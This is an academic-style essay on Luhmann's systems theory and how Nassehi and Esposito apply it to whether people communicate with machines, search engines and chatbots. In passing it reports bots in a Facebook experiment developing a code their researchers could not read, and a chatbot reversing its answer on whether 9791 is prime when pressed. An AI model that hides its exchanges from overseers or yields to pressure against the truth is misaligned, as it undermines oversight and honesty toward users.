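# Armin Nassehi, Luhmann's systems theory, and whether machines can communicate

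## Luhmann's concepts of communication and modern society

Sociologists who follow Niklas Luhmann disagree about whether communication takes place when a person asks a machine something, gets an answer and uses it. In everyday speech, to communicate is to convey something from one mind to another, so whether this counts would depend on whether the machine has anything like a mind. Luhmann's definition does not mention what anybody thinks, and sociologists on both sides have drawn on it.

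Luhmann (1927–1998), who taught sociology at the University of Bielefeld from 1968 to 1993, developed a general theory in which society consists only of communications. Armin Nassehi, professor of sociology at LMU Munich, edited the *Luhmann-Handbuch* with Oliver Jahraus and colleagues. He has used Luhmann's theory to explain digital technology, chiefly in *Muster* (2019; in English *Patterns*, 2024).

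### Information, utterance and understanding

Luhmann wrote in 1990 that communication requires a synthesis of information, utterance and understanding, "including misunderstanding" (quoted by Tække and Paulsen in *Luhmann and the media*). "Utterance" translates the German *Mitteilung* and means the selection of a way to convey the information. Others attribute this selection to someone as an act. Luhmann called all three parts selections because each could have turned out otherwise.

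*Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito 2021), a glossary of the theory with a foreword by Luhmann, illustrates communication with a remark about the weather. A woman tells her husband that it is raining. The information is that it is raining, which she selected from everything else she might have mentioned. The utterance is her saying so at that moment and in that tone, perhaps because he asked or because she would rather stay at home. He understands, in Luhmann's sense, once he distinguishes the information from the utterance. He can then respond to the rain, by asking whether she wants an umbrella, or to her saying so, by asking whether she wants to call off the walk.

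The listener need not understand the speaker's reasons correctly. If she was only making conversation and he hears a complaint, communication has still taken place, and she can correct him in her next sentence. But perceiving something is not enough. Baraldi and colleagues point out that people hear a stomach rumble, but nobody holds the stomach responsible for having selected an utterance, so no communication occurs.

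Luhmann therefore placed human minds outside society, in its environment, by which he meant everything outside a system, including things the system needs. A thought can connect only to other thoughts in the same mind. To share it, a person has to say something, which listeners may interpret differently. A communication is an event that ends as soon as it happens, and it leads to more communication only if another communication takes it up. So a conversation is a chain of communications that runs alongside the participants' separate chains of thought, which never become part of it. The conversation would end if the minds stopped taking part, so society depends on them even though they are not components of it.

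Strictly speaking, then, no human being communicates either, since only society does. The question is whether a machine can occupy the position a person does when others attribute an utterance to her.

Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation*, gives an example of how little a person may have to contribute to be treated as communicating. A man's hand moves involuntarily, and an onlooker takes the movement for a greeting. In Luhmann's terms, the onlooker has distinguished a piece of information (he has seen me, he is friendly) from an utterance (he waved). Communication has occurred although nobody meant to convey anything. If the onlooker waves back, a further communication connects to it. If the man protests that he was not greeting anyone, his protest is itself a communication about the earlier one.

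Luhmann gave a similar domestic example. A housewife eats some of the burnt dinner, and the others suppose she is letting them know that it is still edible. If challenged, she can deny that she was telling them anything. But neither speaker nor listener can easily deny that a spoken sentence was an utterance, so Luhmann considered language the normal basis of communication and gestures a borderline case.

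### Double contingency and attribution

According to Höntsch, the mistaken greeting was only marginally important to Luhmann, because he thought communication also presupposes double contingency between two self-referential systems.

A choice is contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, so that it could have gone another way. Double contingency, a term Luhmann took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, is a situation in which each of two parties could act otherwise and makes its conduct depend on the other's. Two drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge are in this situation, because each could go or wait and wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A driver who finds a tree lying across the bridge may also be unsure what to do, but this is not double contingency because the tree does not adjust to the driver.

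A self-referential system, such as a mind or a society, is one whose operations refer to and build on its own earlier operations. This is why neither driver can simply tell what the other will do. Each driver's next action grows out of thoughts that the other cannot access, so Baraldi and colleagues describe the two as black boxes to one another.

Attribution ends the deadlock. One driver flashes the headlights, and the other can respond because they treat the flash as something the first driver selected. Luhmann distinguished two kinds of attribution. An observer may attribute a selection to the observed party, as that party's action, or to the party's environment, as something the party experienced. In the weather remark, the saying counts as the woman's action and the rain as her experience. Without the attribution to action, nobody would know whom to answer.

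The same selection can be attributed differently depending on who observes it and when. People once attributed law to nature and power to the will of God, but Baraldi and colleagues note that both now count as decisions, of the legal and the political system respectively. An attribution therefore reflects the observer's view, not the inner workings of what is observed. The definition of attribution does not itself prevent a user from attributing an utterance to a machine.

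These parts of the theory are hard to reconcile. If understanding completes communication, and whoever understands does the attributing, then the sender's mind seems irrelevant. It did not matter what the man with the twitching hand was thinking, so by the same reasoning it should not matter whether a machine thinks. But if communication requires double contingency, there must be two parties, each able to act otherwise and each taking the other into account. A machine would then need to be a system of the same general kind as its user.

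The greeting does not decide the matter, because the man is himself a self-referential system. He meant nothing by the movement, but he could have greeted or not, and he can respond to the wave that comes back. A harder test would be a walker at dusk who mistakes a branch for an arm and waves to it. She has distinguished information from utterance as well as anyone does, but there is no second party, so on the stricter reading nothing social has happened. A machine that answers questions seems to fall somewhere between the man and the branch, because its replies vary with what the user types, while the branch's movements do not. The dispute is over whether this counts as making its conduct depend on the user's, in the sense that double contingency requires.

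Luhmann's requirement of double contingency does not by itself rule out communication with machines. He also held that communication in language keeps reproducing the double contingency it needs, which suggests that double contingency is partly a product of communication and not only a precondition for it. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, treats double contingency, rather than the sharing of thoughts, as the defining feature of communication in Luhmann, and introduces a "virtual" form of double contingency to cover algorithms.

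### Function systems, codes and technology

In Luhmann's theory, society consists of communications, and functional differentiation explains why modern society has different kinds of them, and why a court ruling connects to other rulings and not to love letters. Older societies were divided mainly into similar families or tribes, a centre and a periphery, or ranks with an aristocracy at the top. On his account, European society grew too complex for the order of ranks in the eighteenth century, and division by function became the main form. Science, law, the economy, politics, education, religion, art and a few other systems now each deal with their own problem. All of them are indispensable and none is in charge of the rest, so modern society has no top from which anyone could describe or steer the whole. Social classes and nation states persist, but they no longer determine society's basic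 structure.

A function system operates through a binary code, a distinction with two values and no third, such as true/untrue in science, legal/illegal in law, and owning/not owning in the economy. A book, for example, matters in science for whether its claims are true, and in the economy for who owns it and what a buyer will pay for a copy. A false book may outsell a sound one. Sales figures are no evidence in science, and a refutation matters in the economy only to the extent that it affects sales. The two systems still depend on each other, since somebody has to pay for research, but payment cannot make the results true.

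A two-valued code such as true/untrue is fast and widely applicable. A single negation leads from one value to the other, and the code applies to anything that comes up in the system, including communications that belong to another system. When applied to a book, however, it leaves out nearly everything else about the book, such as whether it is beautiful or kind to its subject. The code also requires a claim to be either true or untrue without specifying how to find out which. For that, a system needs what Luhmann called programs, such as the theories and methods of science. Baraldi and colleagues describe distinctions of this strict two-valued type as "technicized", meaning that they simplify the handling of information by leaving aside most of what it implies. Nassehi's explanation of digital technology starts from these codes.

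Luhmann described technology proper in related terms. In *Soziologie des Risikos* (1991) he defined it as a functioning simplification in the medium of causality. A technical device isolates a short sequence of causes and effects from everything else that might affect it, so that the same operation produces the same result each time. In communication, by contrast, one person may reject whatever another says. Luhmann thought acceptance so improbable that society had to develop special means, such as money and power, to make it likely. A pump needs no such means, because it raises water whether or not its users agree about anything or understand how it works.

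Harth and Lorenz (2017) observe in *„Hello World“* that a computer is, at first sight, technology in this sense, since it turns given inputs into given outputs by fixed rules. If that were all it did, there would be little reason to ask whether it can communicate, just as nobody asks this of a pump. But people consult a computer to find out something they did not know, and the result can surprise them. In Luhmann's theory, surprise is what makes something information, so a device that reliably produces it is hard to classify as a simplification that merely works.

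### Luhmann's doubt about computers

Luhmann saw the difficulty in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), the last large work he published, where he compared the computer with older ways of spreading communication. Writing had already separated utterance from understanding, since a reader may open a letter long after its author has died, but the letter still contains what the author wrote. With a computer, whoever enters the data does not know what somebody else will take out, because the machine has processed it in the meantime. Anyone who did know, Luhmann added, would not need the computer. The recipient likewise cannot tell whether anyone meant to convey anything, or what. Harth and Lorenz, who quote these remarks, conclude that the machine becomes an author in its own right. That goes beyond Luhmann, who wrote that the link between the people at either end had broken, but not that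 anything had replaced the author.

In a passage that Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, takes as a starting point, Luhmann asked what would follow if computers came to form a "structural coupling" of their own with minds and with society. A structural coupling is a standing dependence between systems that go on operating separately, as minds and society depend on one another through language. Because the consequences could not be foreseen, he thought every theory of society should leave an undetermined place for them. He considered it a mistake to ask, as people usually do, whether computers work like minds and might replace or surpass them. He also thought it did not matter whether their internal operations can be regarded as communications. Elsewhere in his book, Luhmann asked, but did not answer, "whether and how far" computers could replace or outdo communication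 in constituting society.

Luhmann had raised a deeper doubt in his lectures of 1991–92, later published as *Einführung in die Systemtheorie*. He imagined someone at a screen who calls up one item, follows its references to others and puts together whatever she needs, with no sentence continuing from the one before. Such a user, he said, cannot distinguish between information and utterance. By his own definition, making that distinction completes a communication, so the problem lies partly with the user. Even a capable user has nothing to understand, in his sense, if nothing on the screen counts as someone's utterance.

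Luhmann's description fits browsing a database better than questioning a chatbot. A machine that replies in connected sentences restores the serial order whose loss troubled him, and its replies look like utterances, though it is unclear whose they are. Höntsch quotes the passage at length and thinks other systems theorists have neglected it. In it, Luhmann asked, "Who is now communicating with whom?" and wondered whether his concept of communication was still suitable at all. He suggested that society might already handle important information by procedures that no longer count as communication, or that sociologists might have to form the concept anew, "but how?" He told his students that he had no answer.

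## Nassehi on digital technology, learning machines and communication

Nassehi (2024) begins *Patterns* with the question of what problem digitalization solves, rather than the one Luhmann left open. Machines that might take part in communication come up only in the second half of the book. He thinks most writers on the subject take digital technology as given and study its effects on jobs, privacy or how people see themselves. He wants to know why a technology that nobody designed for its present uses spread so quickly into almost every part of society.

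Nassehi starts from the intuition that a technology succeeds only if it fits the society that takes it up. Radio is one of his examples. Before it could have an audience, there had to be a state used to addressing everybody from a centre, enough material worth broadcasting, and millions of people who might want to buy a receiver. The inventors' intentions explain very little of radio's success.

Nassehi calls his question functional and compares it to a function in mathematics, where both x and y can vary. Likewise, he wants to fix neither the problem nor the solution in advance, and by "solution" he means only that things can go on. So he does not claim that somebody noticed a difficulty in modern society and built the computer to deal with it.

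### Regularities that nobody can see unaided

Nassehi argues that digitalization responds to the complexity of modern society and, above all, to its regularity. People feel that they choose partners and shop as they please, yet their choices form patterns. In an aristocratic society, everyone could see the social order because it looked the same from the top and the bottom. Functional differentiation ended that shared view. The patterns that remain are too numerous and tangled to see with the naked eye.

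*Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* (Dittmar and Kirschsieper, 2020), a review of the German edition, traces how Nassehi's argument moves from this point to the computer. He holds that people have discovered society three times. The first was in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when states began to compile social statistics. Officials turned features of the population into countable data and recombined them to work out how much food or how many sewers a city needed. Nassehi already calls this digital because the data were countable, and he attributes data processing to the centralised nation state rather than the computer.

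In the mid-twentieth century, reformers tried to open education to groups it had excluded. The social structure resisted their efforts, which made it visible. Today companies and public authorities use computers to find patterns in what people buy and whom they marry. Nassehi thinks these findings may be the strongest empirical proof that a social order precedes individual behaviour. He also thinks they explain why many people dislike digital culture, which shows them how predictable they are.

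Nassehi therefore uses "digital" in a wide sense, so his claim that modern society was digital before it had computers is less strange than it sounds. He does accept that something has changed. The old statisticians were interested in the average person, to help the state plan, whereas businesses now look for individual cases and small groups, and make their money from the traces people leave in everyday life.

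Dittmar and Kirschsieper find this part of the argument entirely convincing but almost trivial, since anyone with a lot to calculate can use a computer. They also think that by stressing how alike the three discoveries are, Nassehi plays down who is making them and for what purpose. Shapiro, in *Armin Nassehi*, objects that the book reduces digital society to data and statistical patterns, leaving out such things as virtual reality and the text of computer code. That objection has some force here, because a need to find hidden patterns explains why a supermarket would analyse its customers' receipts but explains little about a machine that answers when somebody speaks to it.

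### Binary codes and bits

Nassehi makes a bolder argument, which he takes from Luhmann's account of function systems. He thinks these systems can become so varied because their codes are simple, with only two values. Scientists can maintain any number of conflicting theories and methods because they must all come back to whether a claim is true or false. Digital technology also has only two values, 0 and 1, and engineers have built an enormous variety of things on them. Nassehi argues more generally that digital technology and function systems solve a similar problem of order, namely how to develop varied forms in a simple medium. He adds that a society with a different structure would have had no use for digital technology.

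Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*, explains that on Nassehi's view the same principle appears both as a technique of society and in hardware, and that computers do not form another function system alongside law and science. Function systems scan their surroundings for patterns and rearrange what they find by their own logic, rather than copying the world as it is. Nassehi sees data processing as a more radical version of this.

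Nassehi also thinks that digital technology, like the codes of science, the economy and other social systems, contains hardly any rule for stopping. Scientists cannot use the distinction between true and untrue to decide when they have found out enough, and a firm cannot use the economy's code to decide when it owns enough. On his account, people who are alarmed that nobody can contain digital technology are noticing something that has been true of their society since the eighteenth century.

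Dittmar and Kirschsieper doubt that a computer's bits are like a function system's code. Nassehi says that a function system's code gives it a "hold", but they cannot see what hold bits give a computer, since programmers can build any software they like on them. The code of science excludes whatever has no bearing on truth, whereas bits can store any content, including a poem, a proof or a forged invoice. Engineers could also swap every 0 and 1 in a machine without users noticing, if they adjusted the rest of the machine to match, but scientists who swapped true and untrue would have to reject everything they now accept.

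The two reviewers also question whether this kind of similarity can explain how digital technology spread. They concede that Nassehi says his explanation is functional, not causal, so he does not have to show that legal or scientific codes led anyone to invent the computer. But for a functional explanation, he still has to name the problem that codes and bits both solve. If a code creates order by limiting what counts, and bits set no such limit, they do not seem to solve the same problem.

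Nassehi does not always keep to the modest version, either. He writes that the success of digitalization "is to be explained only by" the expectations, or the processing power, of the society in which it happens, and that digitality would have disappeared long ago if it had not suited this society. These claims are about why digitality spread and lasted, so it is fair to ask for evidence that the binary form made a difference. The alphabet suggests that it may not have. A couple of dozen letters are enough to write every book in a language, and aristocratic societies used them for centuries, so building variety on a simple medium is not peculiar to modern society.

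The parallel about stopping rules still holds despite the objection, since neither a code nor a bit limits how much people can build on it. But the parallel does not explain why anyone wanted computers. Nassehi's argument about hidden regularities explains that better, and it would work equally well if computers used ten values instead of two.

Dickel has a different worry, about systems theory in general. Before a computer can process anything, some device has to translate it into 0s and 1s, and much is lost or ignored in the translation. Theorists who already think of society as information processing tend to overlook this step. He suggests that they study interfaces, where the analogue becomes digital.

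### Machines as counterparts

Nassehi's argument about patterns and codes explains why modern society took to computers, but it is compatible with either view on whether a computer can take part in communication.

Nassehi discusses machines themselves in chapters 5 and 6. In the introduction, he says that digital technology owes part of its success to its "technicity", meaning the fact that it is technology. According to Dickel, he relies here on Luhmann's remark that technology can couple very different kinds of things. A physical signal may set off a communication, and a communication may lead a person's brain to make them pull a lever. On this description, a machine can trigger communication without taking part in it, as when a fire alarm prompts people to discuss whether to leave the building.

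Chapter 5, "Functioning Technology", has sections called "Communicating technology" and "Invisible technology and the Turing test". In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell from the replies alone which is which. The test measures what an observer is prepared to attribute to a hidden partner, whatever Turing meant it to show about thinking, so it is a natural subject for a sociologist of Luhmann's school.

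Chapter 6 is about learning technology. One of its headings, "Abductive machines?", refers to abduction, the inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Another, "Experiencing and acting machines", takes up Luhmann's two kinds of attribution. This is the closest of Nassehi's themes to the dispute over whether machines can communicate, although people can attribute an action to a machine that understands nothing. The chapter closes with "Artificial, bodily, and incomplete intelligence". In the introduction, Nassehi says that the debate on artificial intelligence will affect how people understand their own intelligence, "which we label 'natural'".

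Nassehi's most direct statement about a machine as a counterpart is on page 223 of *Muster*. He writes that more and more situations are arising in which "we" get into double contingency with a technical system. Höntsch reports that he has his car's navigation device in mind. According to the contents list published by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, the section "The privilege of making mistakes" begins on that page, right after a section about the Turing test.

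A driver using a navigation device is in a situation much more like two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge than one driver facing a fallen tree. When the device tells her to turn left, she may turn or drive on, and its next instruction depends on which she does. She also takes the device into account, for instance when she ignores an instruction because she knows it will find another route. She usually cannot tell why it recommends one road over another on a given morning.

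But the two drivers also act on expectations about each other. One waits because he expects the other to go, and she may guess that he expects this. An ordinary navigation device registers where the car is and works out the same new route whether the driver distrusted its advice or did not hear it. A thermostat also adjusts to what people in the room do, but hardly anyone would call that double contingency. If Nassehi means the sentence literally, the example is not enough to support it.

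He may mean the weaker claim that drivers treat the device as though it could do otherwise and had them in mind. The wording allows this reading because it describes a situation that "we" get into, not one that the device is in. But the sentence contains no "as if", and Höntsch considers it at least imprecise.

Dickel finds that Nassehi argues about modern society and leaves Luhmann's basic theory of the social more or less untouched, whereas Esposito and Dirk Baecker, another sociologist of the school, try to extend that theory to cover communication with machines. If Dickel is right, double contingency in *Muster* should still require two self-referential systems, and the sentence about the car would be a loose way of speaking. But Dickel also reports that Nassehi regards the world of data as self-referential, and Shapiro quotes Nassehi as saying that data refer to "nothing other than"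 themselves. This could support a literal reading of the sentence about the car, but it would not be enough, because data that refer only to other data are not yet a party that takes a driver into account.

The weaker reading seems slightly more likely. On either reading, the sentence is only about double contingency. Nassehi does not say in it that the device makes or understands an utterance, or that people attribute its instructions to it as actions. One remark about his car is not enough to count him among those who accept machines as participants in communication.

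### What he has said since 2023

*Patterns* came out in English more than a year after ChatGPT, but Nassehi finished the original in April 2019. In his preface to the English edition, dated November 2023, he repeats that he wanted to explain why digital technology "is related fundamentally to the structure of modern society", and does not mention generative AI. The omission probably means little, since the preface is a page made up mostly of thanks.

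In April 2024 he called AI "as ambivalent as any technology" in an interview summarised in London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence, Society and Ethics* (2024). He pointed out that people had had the same discussion about splitting the atom and about television, which critics accused of flattening information. He had made a similar point in 2019, when he compared complaints about television to Socrates's preference for conversation over writing and saw both as attempts to ennoble the older form. He also attributed the many uses of AI to simpler pattern recognition. This is the theory of *Muster* with little change. It fits the analysis of shopping data better than it fits chatbots, which people mostly ask for new texts.

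Nassehi states his view more fully in his editorial for *KI 007* (2025), an issue of the German quarterly Kursbuch devoted to AI agents. The magazine had asked various people whether AI could replace them, and Nassehi asked ChatGPT whether it could replace his colleague Peter Felixberger. It replied that AIs could imitate Felixberger but not replace him. Nassehi comments that this answer might have been ironic if ChatGPT had consciousness, by which he means the ability to make itself a topic while dealing with something else. As it is, he says, the answer is merely an accurate description of a technology.

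Nassehi notices both what the answer contains and how it comes across, since he calls it laconic, but he declines to attribute the irony to anyone. His reading comes close to Luhmann's distinction between information and utterance, but he does not discuss whether communication took place when he read the reply. His denial of consciousness does not settle that question under Luhmann's definition. In the same issue of Kursbuch, the writer Sibylle Anderl goes further, saying that language models neither understand nor feel anything. She means understanding in the everyday sense, and Nassehi's editorial contains no comparable claim in either that sense or Luhmann's.

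He is more interested in the fact that a difference between imitating and replacing comes up at all with a piece of technology. The difference shrinks as the systems improve, at what he calls an incredible speed, and he regards this as the real challenge. He expects agents to take over routine tasks, perhaps with the air of "a natural communication partner". "Air" translates *Anmutung*, the impression that something gives, which leaves open whether there is a partner behind it. As agents take over these tasks, people would deal with the difference in practice and eventually stop seeing it, as they did with the telephone. He believes a new technology only really works once it has become routine in this way.

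Nassehi's emphasis has changed more than his theory. In the introduction to *Muster*, he mentioned the puzzle of "whom to attribute knowledge to when intelligent algorithms conduct epistemic processes", but listed it among topics that others had long discussed and that were side effects of his actual subject. In the Kursbuch editorial, the question of attribution runs through the whole issue. He now writes that attributing things to "the" human being was always a makeshift solution, and that the new technology takes the idea of the author apart more plainly than any author has. He uses the phrase "attribution catastrophe" for a series by the photographer Olaf Unverzart, who briefly described his own photographs to ChatGPT, had it generate pictures from the descriptions, and set the results beside the originals.

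Nassehi says that knowledge, argument, power and control are at stake when attribution becomes more complicated. He does not say in the editorial how a court should treat a machine-drafted text, who gets the credit when a machine finds a scientific result, or who answers for a political decision based on a machine's advice. Readers might have expected a theorist of function systems to address these questions, because each system has its own way of deciding who did what.

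He returns to authorship in the last line of the editorial, where he remarks that a human being wrote it. Readers have only his word for this. In *Muster* Nassehi recalls typing his thesis of about 350 pages on an East German typewriter, on which every correction left a visible mark. On his first computer, corrections left no trace, and a half-finished text looked as good as a finished one.

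## Esposito's artificial communication and where Nassehi differs

Nassehi writes that AI agents may seem like communication partners, but leaves open whether they are. Elena Esposito, who wrote the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann* with two others, has worked on that question since the early 1990s. She begins her 2017 article with the sentence "Algorithms are social agents" and ends it without deciding whether dealing with them is communication. In her later work, she concludes that it is.

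### Machines that no longer imitate the mind

Artificial intelligence researchers spent decades trying to make machines think as people do. According to Esposito, programs began to work well when their designers gave this up. She borrows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's comparison with flight, which people achieved once they stopped building machines that flapped their wings.

Esposito's main example is translation. In *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("Communication with incomprehensible machines", 2024), she recalls that programmers once taught computers grammar and vocabulary as one teaches a pupil, and that "a big fan of your work" was translated into German as a large ventilator. Newer programs look for regularities in huge collections of multilingual text. She says they translate from Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language.

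In her view, such programs reproduce the ability to communicate. As she reads the Turing test, a judge who mistakes the machine for a person has found that it can take part in a conversation, but has learned nothing about intelligence, which the test does not define. She adds that the ability to communicate is what people need from a machine. Facebook once ran an experiment in which two programs developed their own code for exchanging results. The researchers could not read it, and the company stopped the experiment because it wanted bots that could talk to people.

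The translation example shows that designers stopped writing down the rules of grammar, but the trained program may still contain something like a grammar. Esposito infers that the programs lack understanding mostly from how they work. Her thesis about communication does not depend on that inference, because a machine that did understand would qualify as a partner more easily. She concentrates on a machine that does not understand because this is the hard case. Most theories of communication fail here because they require sender and receiver to end up with some content in common, and a machine without thoughts has none to share.

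Luhmann's three selections don't require this, and Esposito stresses that his definition of communication starts from the receiver. If a reader mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an interpretation of it, communication has taken place, even though Montale only wanted to remember what to buy.

Esposito concedes that Montale was at least a thinking person. The case is different when the partner does not think and the user knows it. People also get information from rocks, symptoms and watches without communicating with them, so she needs a criterion that counts some machines as communication partners but excludes watches. Her criterion is double contingency, which she calls "the defining condition of any communicative event". A watch does not meet it, because people don't get angry with a watch for being late or decide what to do by considering what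 it might do instead.

### From the card index to the search engine

This criterion seems to exclude every machine, because an algorithm follows its instructions and cannot do otherwise. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster observed that when an ordinary machine becomes unpredictable, people think it is broken. Yet the designers of learning algorithms want results that are surprising and useful. If the machine has no contingency of its own, the surprise has to come from somewhere else.

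It can come from the user. Luhmann kept a box of densely cross-referenced file cards for decades, and in 1981 he published an account of his communication with it. Esposito argues that if he had only pulled out a note he had forgotten, he would have been remembering, which is not communicating with oneself. But a query activated the cross-references and produced new combinations that he had never stored.

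Esposito calls this virtual contingency. The word "virtual" comes from optics, where a mirror shows a real object where it is not. Höntsch explains that users find their own contingency in the card index or the computer but no longer recognise it as their own, so they can surprise themselves.

Esposito sees something similar in robot toys, onto which children and old people project their own moods and meanings. A toy that reacts makes this easier than a doll does. Other adults behave in much the same way. In experiments, people judged a computer's work more kindly if they used that same computer to give their verdict, as if they were being polite to it.

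But she thinks this has narrow limits. The person in front of the mirror sees one observer from two angles, and "two cases of simple contingency do not make up double contingency". Luhmann's box was also a partner only for him. Scholars who consult it now communicate with Luhmann through the box, not with the box itself.

A networked algorithm can draw on other people instead. The contingency its users then encounter comes neither from themselves nor, Esposito adds, from the machine. Her model is PageRank, the method for ordering search results that Google's founders introduced in 1998. Competing search engines relied on experts to organise the web. PageRank ignores a page's content and ranks it by the links it receives from other pages, giving more weight to links from pages that rank high themselves.

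In its simplest form, each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, and its own rank is the sum of what it receives:

R(p) = sum of R(q) / L(q), over all pages q that link to p,

where L(q) is the number of links on page q. The definition is circular, but it can still have a solution. Imagine a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. If the ranks add up to 1, then A and C get 0.4 each and B gets 0.2. Page A has one incoming link and C has two, yet they tie, because C passes its whole rank to A. Nobody had to read a word of any page.

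Whoever placed a link could have chosen another, and did not know who would later search or for what. Google later added further signals, more than 200 by its own account, and the system also uses what searchers click on, how long they read and how they rephrase a query. Each search can therefore slightly alter what later searchers find. The person searching gets an answer to her own question, made from the decisions of people who have never heard of her. Esposito calls this virtual double contingency, in which "each user faces the contingency of all the others".

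The account fits search very well but fits another of her examples, AlphaGo, less well. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that no observer had expected, the 37th of one game. Players studied it and changed their strategies, and Lee won the fourth game with an equally improbable move of his own. Esposito maintains that algorithms cannot generate contingency independently and can only find possibilities implicit in the data people supply. But she also reports that AlphaGo started from the games of amateurs and then played millions of games against itself. Very little of move 37 can have come from those amateurs. It may have been implicit in the rules of Go, but the rules don't contain the choices of other users. Virtual double contingency therefore does not explain where the surprise comes from when a machine learns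 mainly from its own trials.

### One-sided communication

Esposito uses "artificial communication" to mean communication with an algorithm that somebody has built to act as a partner, in which the user does not communicate with the builder. Reading a book is not artificial communication, because the reader communicates with the author. Working out how to use a corkscrew is not either, because the person communicates with neither the corkscrew nor its maker.

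Esposito's best-known sentence is that the user communicates with the machine "even if the machine does not communicate with the user". Höntsch quotes it as her general position that communication needs only one self-referential partner. But she wrote it about the card index and the robot toys, and went on to say that learning algorithms "apparently" do communicate with their users.

The sentence is odd in Luhmann's terms, because a communication is a single event, not something one party does to another. It makes more sense when applied step by step to an exchange with a chatbot. A user types a question. If the program does not understand, in Luhmann's sense of telling the information from its utterance, nobody completes this communication. The program then returns a reply, and the user completes a communication by treating the reply as something said in answer to her. On this reading, all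 the communications in the exchange run from the program to the user, and her questions prompt them.

It is harder to say whether the user can tell information from utterance. Esposito grants that it is pointless to ask what the people who entered the data meant, since they could not know how anyone would use it. Asking what the algorithm meant is also pointless, because it meant nothing. She concludes that understanding is "no longer oriented to the meaning of an utterance", and considers this the real innovation. A critic could reply that Luhmann's definition therefore no longer applies, since he had worried about a user at a screen who could no longer distinguish information from utterance. Esposito insists that communication still requires both utterance and understanding. The user can still notice that the machine gave this answer and not another, and attribute that selection to the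 machine. The resulting utterance has no purpose behind it, so it is enough for communication only if the user's attribution is sufficient.

Esposito was not entirely settled on the point in 2017. She made double contingency the defining condition of communication, but allowed that the card index supplies only "a surrogate" of it. She wrote that communication with the box had occurred, and two pages later called it "alleged". She also thought that one-sided cases had to remain exceptions, because people could not coordinate very many of them, but then observed that algorithms were making them common. She ended by letting readers either amend the concept of communication or decide that algorithms are not partners, so long as they described what was happening adequately.

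### After ChatGPT

Esposito dropped the question mark from the title of her 2017 article, *Artificial Communication?*, when she published her 2022 book, *Artificial Communication: How Algorithms Produce Social Intelligence*. In her 2024 essay, which grew out of lectures she gave in Graz in November 2023, she hypothesizes that machines have learned for the first time to take part in communication. She is blunter in a later article, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, where she writes that algorithms "have learned to participate in communication" and says of ChatGPT and similar systems, "One communicates with the algorithm."

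Much of the underlying theory is the same. Esposito still denies that the machine understands anything or that it is an alter ego, a second self with its own perspective on the world. She still attributes its performance to people, and in the 2024 essay she describes their role more exactly. People wrote the texts from which a language model learns which word is likely to follow. Other people correct and grade its answers, and the developers use these judgements to train it further. Users also learn to word their requests to get better answers. The model, she says, couples the contingency of the person asking with the combined contingency of everyone who has put something on the internet. In 2017 she called this virtual double contingency. She now calls it virtual contingency, a term she had earlier used for a user's own reflected choices.

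Some of her evidence that machines don't understand is dated. She quotes an exchange in which a user asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is, and then kept asking whether it was sure. The chatbot answered no, then yes, then no again. She takes this to show that the program follows the latest cue without being convinced of anything. An early chatbot's mistake in arithmetic is weak evidence about later ones, but, as before, her thesis about communication doesn't depend on it.

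Esposito's view of search engines, however, has changed. In 2017 she called Google the "symbol" of the new approach and held that the information it produced could be attributed only to algorithms. By 2024 she was describing a search engine as an improved library catalogue, whose users end up communicating with the people who wrote what they find. With ChatGPT, she treats the program itself as the partner, because someone who asks it for a birthday song for a sixteen-year-old daughter in the style of Taylor Swift gets a text that nobody had written. The two accounts could be reconciled by attributing the ranking to the algorithm and the pages to their authors. Still, she worked out virtual double contingency for the search engine, which is no longer her example of a machine as partner.

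In her article on ChatGPT, Esposito also no longer uses double contingency to define a partner. An algorithm can be one if its contributions enable users to produce relevant information of their own. By that criterion alone, the watch would count as a partner after all. She does say that the algorithm tailors its replies to the particular request and its circumstances, which a watch cannot do, but this is a looser test than the one she set in 2017.

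So Esposito changed her view, not only her wording. Her account of where the machine's surprises come from is almost the same, but she now answers yes to a question she had left to her readers. ChatGPT made that answer more plausible because its replies look more like someone's utterances than a list of links does. But this resemblance does not show that one party who understands is enough for communication, and the argument for that is still missing.

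### Two different questions

Esposito does not discuss Nassehi in the 2017 article, which appeared before *Muster*, or in her essay and article on ChatGPT. The closest she comes is citing her own chapter on risk and computers in a 1997 volume he co-edited. Dickel and Höntsch compare the two, but neither cites a passage in which Esposito or Nassehi responds to the other.

Nassehi wants to explain why modern society took up digital technology, while Esposito wants to explain what happens when somebody asks an algorithm a question and learns something new. Neither explanation depends on the other. The two writers sometimes use the same material for these different purposes. Nassehi brings up Socrates's distrust of writing to show that people have always complained about new media. Esposito returns to this complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* and finds a mistake that she thinks critics of ChatGPT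 repeat. Plato was right that people would lose the ability to memorise, but he judged writing by its effect on the mind and overlooked that a society with books can remember far more.

Dickel's contrast between Nassehi and Esposito relies on a distinction German sociologists make between *Sozialtheorie*, a theory of what makes anything social at all, and *Gesellschaftstheorie*, a theory of a particular society, such as the modern one. Functional differentiation belongs to *Gesellschaftstheorie*. Communication and double contingency belong to *Sozialtheorie*, which Nassehi leaves essentially as Luhmann made it and Esposito tries to extend. The contrast seems right, though her extension is small. She keeps the three selections and the priority of the receiver, and adds a form of double contingency that needs only one thinking party. That is still a substantial revision if Luhmann meant double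 contingency to hold between two self-referential systems.

Dickel also gives a reason to think each approach is incomplete without the other. A theory that allows for people attributing communication to machines does not explain why they have started to do so routinely. Dickel argues that chatbots work only in a society whose members are already used to chatting, and so accept a few lines of text on a screen as a person's contribution. Nassehi explained the success of radio in the same way, by what listeners and broadcasters were already doing.

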